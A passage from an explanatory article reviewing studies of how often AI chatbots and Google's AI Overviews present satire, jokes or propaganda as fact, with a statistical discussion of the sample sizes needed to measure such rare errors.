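
Many searches that lead to a joke, such as "how many rocks should i eat", also contain a false premise. But the altered details in this test were deliberately subtle, whereas a model can use general knowledge to reject the idea of eating rocks. Suzgun and colleagues treat the figures as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday performance.

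In the same study, accuracy on the questions about the United States and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points when search was switched off. The drop is unsurprising for same-day news, but the test shows that outsiders can separate the training route from the retrieval route in some commercial models by switching search off.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports better results on false premises. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

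NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a page of results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked the false stories most of the time, while the summaries on Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Google objected that the queries were rare and that some of the supposed failures gave useful context.

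Unlike satirists, propagandists want people to believe what they write, so they leave no deliberate clues that it is false. This should make propaganda harder to recognise than a joke. But fact-checkers look for propaganda and publish corrections that a search can find, and nobody routinely does this for jokes. The test therefore can't show whether the rate for jokes would be higher or lower.

Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have routinely asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claim they have been checking just before publishing an article on it. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. The claims were also ones that had already misled people or seemed likely to.

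Most of the errors involved fake or mislabelled pictures, but at least two were context-mixing failures that text-based tests miss. ChatGPT described a video game clip as real footage of Israel's missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier. Neither clip was necessarily made as a hoax. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the videos, and that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product. Google made a similar complaint and added that the Gemini models were out of date.

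### Accuracy tests of AI Overviews

The EBU left AI Overviews out of its study because they often didn't appear for current news questions. Two independent tests have since examined them on a large scale.

Oumi, an AI company working for *The New York Times*, tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions published by OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer Gemini model. The answers also became harder to check, as the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the correct ones in October and 56% in February, The Decoder reports.

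A Google spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old test with known mistakes, and didn't reflect what people search for. The last objection matters most here because a set of questions with known factual answers will contain few for which a joke is the best match, so we can learn little about satire from the 9% of answers that were wrong.

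TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most-cited of 5,380 sources in the test. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time, and inaccurate ones 7%. That difference is small, and harder questions could explain it, since a system may cite Facebook when it finds nothing better. But user-written content was still common in Google's answers two years after the company had promised to limit it.

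Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and entered each into Google. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries (about 7,600) and for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it.

The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1% of all claims and didn't mention 7.0%, at least in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve. Google told NPR that an overview sometimes combines several pages and that its system runs related searches in the background.

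This test measured whether the cited pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, so most of Google's answer about eating rocks would have passed. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility had little connection with how faithfully the overview reported it. Better sources would therefore reduce errors in which the overview faithfully repeats a joke, while more faithful summaries would reduce claims that the cited pages don't support.

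Trending searches are also a poor place to look for data voids, because a subject that many people search for has usually attracted serious coverage. But Xu and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could compare the cited web addresses with a list of known satirical sites and read every overview that cites one. This would give a minimum rate of such errors in real searches, since it would miss forum jokes and republished copies.

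*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring how often chatbots cite satire. The researchers tested four assistants on 100 false or disputed claims on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. They rated the sites that the assistants cited, with satire as one of eight possible ratings. The main results group sites as credible or non-credible and give no separate rate for satire. Non-credible sites made up 0.7% of Perplexity's rated citations and 2.3% of GPT-4o's, with GPT-5 and Qwen Chat in between.

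Bad citations can do harm even when they are rare. Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on them.

### How anecdotes mislead

Without a measured rate, most people judge the problem from the examples they have seen, which are a very unrepresentative sample. Some of the bias makes assistants seem to present jokes as fact more often than they do. Millions of people can see a screenshot of an answer that Google gave only a few times. After the first examples spread in May 2024, Google noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed intended to produce more errors. If 100,000 people each try a silly question and one in 1,000 gets a silly answer, 100 people will have new screenshots to share, even if the system never makes such errors on ordinary searches.

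Some of the screenshots are also fake, though Google didn't say how many in 2024 and had an obvious reason to stress them. An outsider often can't tell a fake screenshot from a real one of an answer that has since changed.

Other biases make the errors look rarer. A user has to recognise an error before reporting it, which is easy with the glue advice but difficult with a plausible joke. The people who noticed Google repeating the stories about Cwmbran's roundabouts and Cape Breton's time zone had made up those stories themselves. Someone who only wanted to know about the roundabouts would probably have believed the answer. Many blended recipes may also go unnoticed.

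Companies also fix the failures that people report. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Ahdritz and Kleiman noted that in July 2025 Google still wasn't showing overviews for the queries behind the glue and rocks answers. Tests that repeat famous failures will therefore overestimate how well a system handles queries that nobody has publicised.

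Public reports can misrepresent both how common these errors are and how absurd they tend to be, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a search engine presents jokes as fact 1,000 times in a month, and 50 of these errors are absurd and 950 plausible. Users post half of the absurd ones but notice and post only one in 500 of the plausible ones. The public then sees 25 absurd errors and about two plausible ones, which is fewer than 3% of the total. More than 90% of the posted errors are absurd, compared with 5% of all the errors.

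The biases don't cancel out predictably. The number of viral examples is compatible with a very low error rate or a fairly high one, and a drop in that number could mean that systems have improved, errors are being fixed faster or users have lost interest in sharing them.

### The sample a direct measurement would need

Researchers could measure the error rate directly by taking a random sample of real searches, collecting the answers and counting those that present a joke as fact. If these errors are rare, the sample would have to be very large.

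Suppose the true error rate is p and the sample contains n independent answers. Each answer avoids the error with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If an assistant makes errors at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A sample of n answers with no errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate above about 3/n.

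| Rate to rule out | Answers needed, with no errors among them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 7 million | 21 million |

Rates this low matter because of the number of users. *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of medical answers from October 2026, puts monthly users of AI Overviews at 2.5 billion. If each of them saw one overview a month, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 25,000 errors a month.

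The existing studies are much too small to rule out such a rate. If Xu and colleagues had checked all of their roughly 7,600 overviews for jokes and found none, they could have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 2,500. Even if the three known cases in the EBU study were a complete count from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 310.

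Finding errors in a sample of n answers also raises the upper limit on the error rate, from 3/n with no errors to about 4.7/n with one. Ruling out a high rate takes far fewer answers than measuring a low one. To estimate a rate to within about 20%, a researcher needs roughly 100 errors, which means checking 10 million answers if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

The formula also assumes that the graders catch every error. If they catch only half, the study needs 600,000 answers to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000. Plausible jokes don't sound odd, so they are hard for graders to spot, just as they are for users. A grader would have to trace claims to their origin.

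False alarms are a problem too. A program that screens 300,000 answers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will produce about 300 false alarms, compared with three real errors if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. People could check the 303 flagged answers in a few days. Grading all 300,000 would be much harder, since each of the EBU's 271 journalists would have to grade about 1,100 answers instead of 11.

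A random sample of searches is the hardest requirement for outsiders to meet, because only Google has a full record of what people ask. Public lists of trending searches leave out the rare queries that Google blamed for most of its odd answers. Google could draw the sample from its own records and let an independent group grade the answers, but it has published no such study.

### Testing data voids separately

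A joke is unlikely to be the best match for most questions in a random sample, so those questions provide little information about these errors. Testing data voids separately would provide more information from far fewer answers.

The overall rate of these errors is the sum of two parts:

overall rate = share of searches that are voids × error rate in voids + share of other searches × error rate elsewhere

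Suppose, with invented figures, that one search in 10,000 is a void query, meaning one whose best match is a joke. If the system presents the joke as fact for 20% of void queries and makes no such errors elsewhere, its overall error rate is 1 in 50,000. A random sample of 300,000 answers would contain about 30 void queries and six errors. A test of 300 void queries would produce about 60 errors and measure the 20% rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

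The difference matters most when judging a fix. If Google halved the error rate in voids, the expected number of errors in the random sample would fall from six to three, which could easily be chance. In the test on voids, it would fall from about 60 to about 30, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

Some evidence supports this attention to voids. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The SMeL Test had similar results, but it placed its documents directly in the prompt, whereas a deployed system retrieves its own pages and may not show an answer at all.

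Researchers could test real products by collecting several hundred little-known satirical articles, April Fools' stories and forum jokes, keeping only those whose subject has no serious coverage. They would write a neutral and a leading question about each, as NPR and NewsGuard did, and ask each question several times because answers vary. Cases where no AI answer appeared would be counted separately from cases where the system recognised the joke. Forum jokes should also be counted separately, since every model that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested treated Reddit as more reliable than the other unreliable sources.

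The questions would have to stay private until the test was over, or companies could fix the answers one by one. Publishing the questions afterwards would make them useless for later tests, as news coverage did with glue and bixonimania, so each round would need new jokes.

The test would measure the error rate for data voids known to contain a joke. Estimating the rate for all searches would require knowing what share of them fall into such voids, which only the search companies can measure. The test would also miss errors on questions that have good answers, such as how to keep cheese on a pizza. A second set of questions, for which the web has both a joke and a serious page, would cover those errors.
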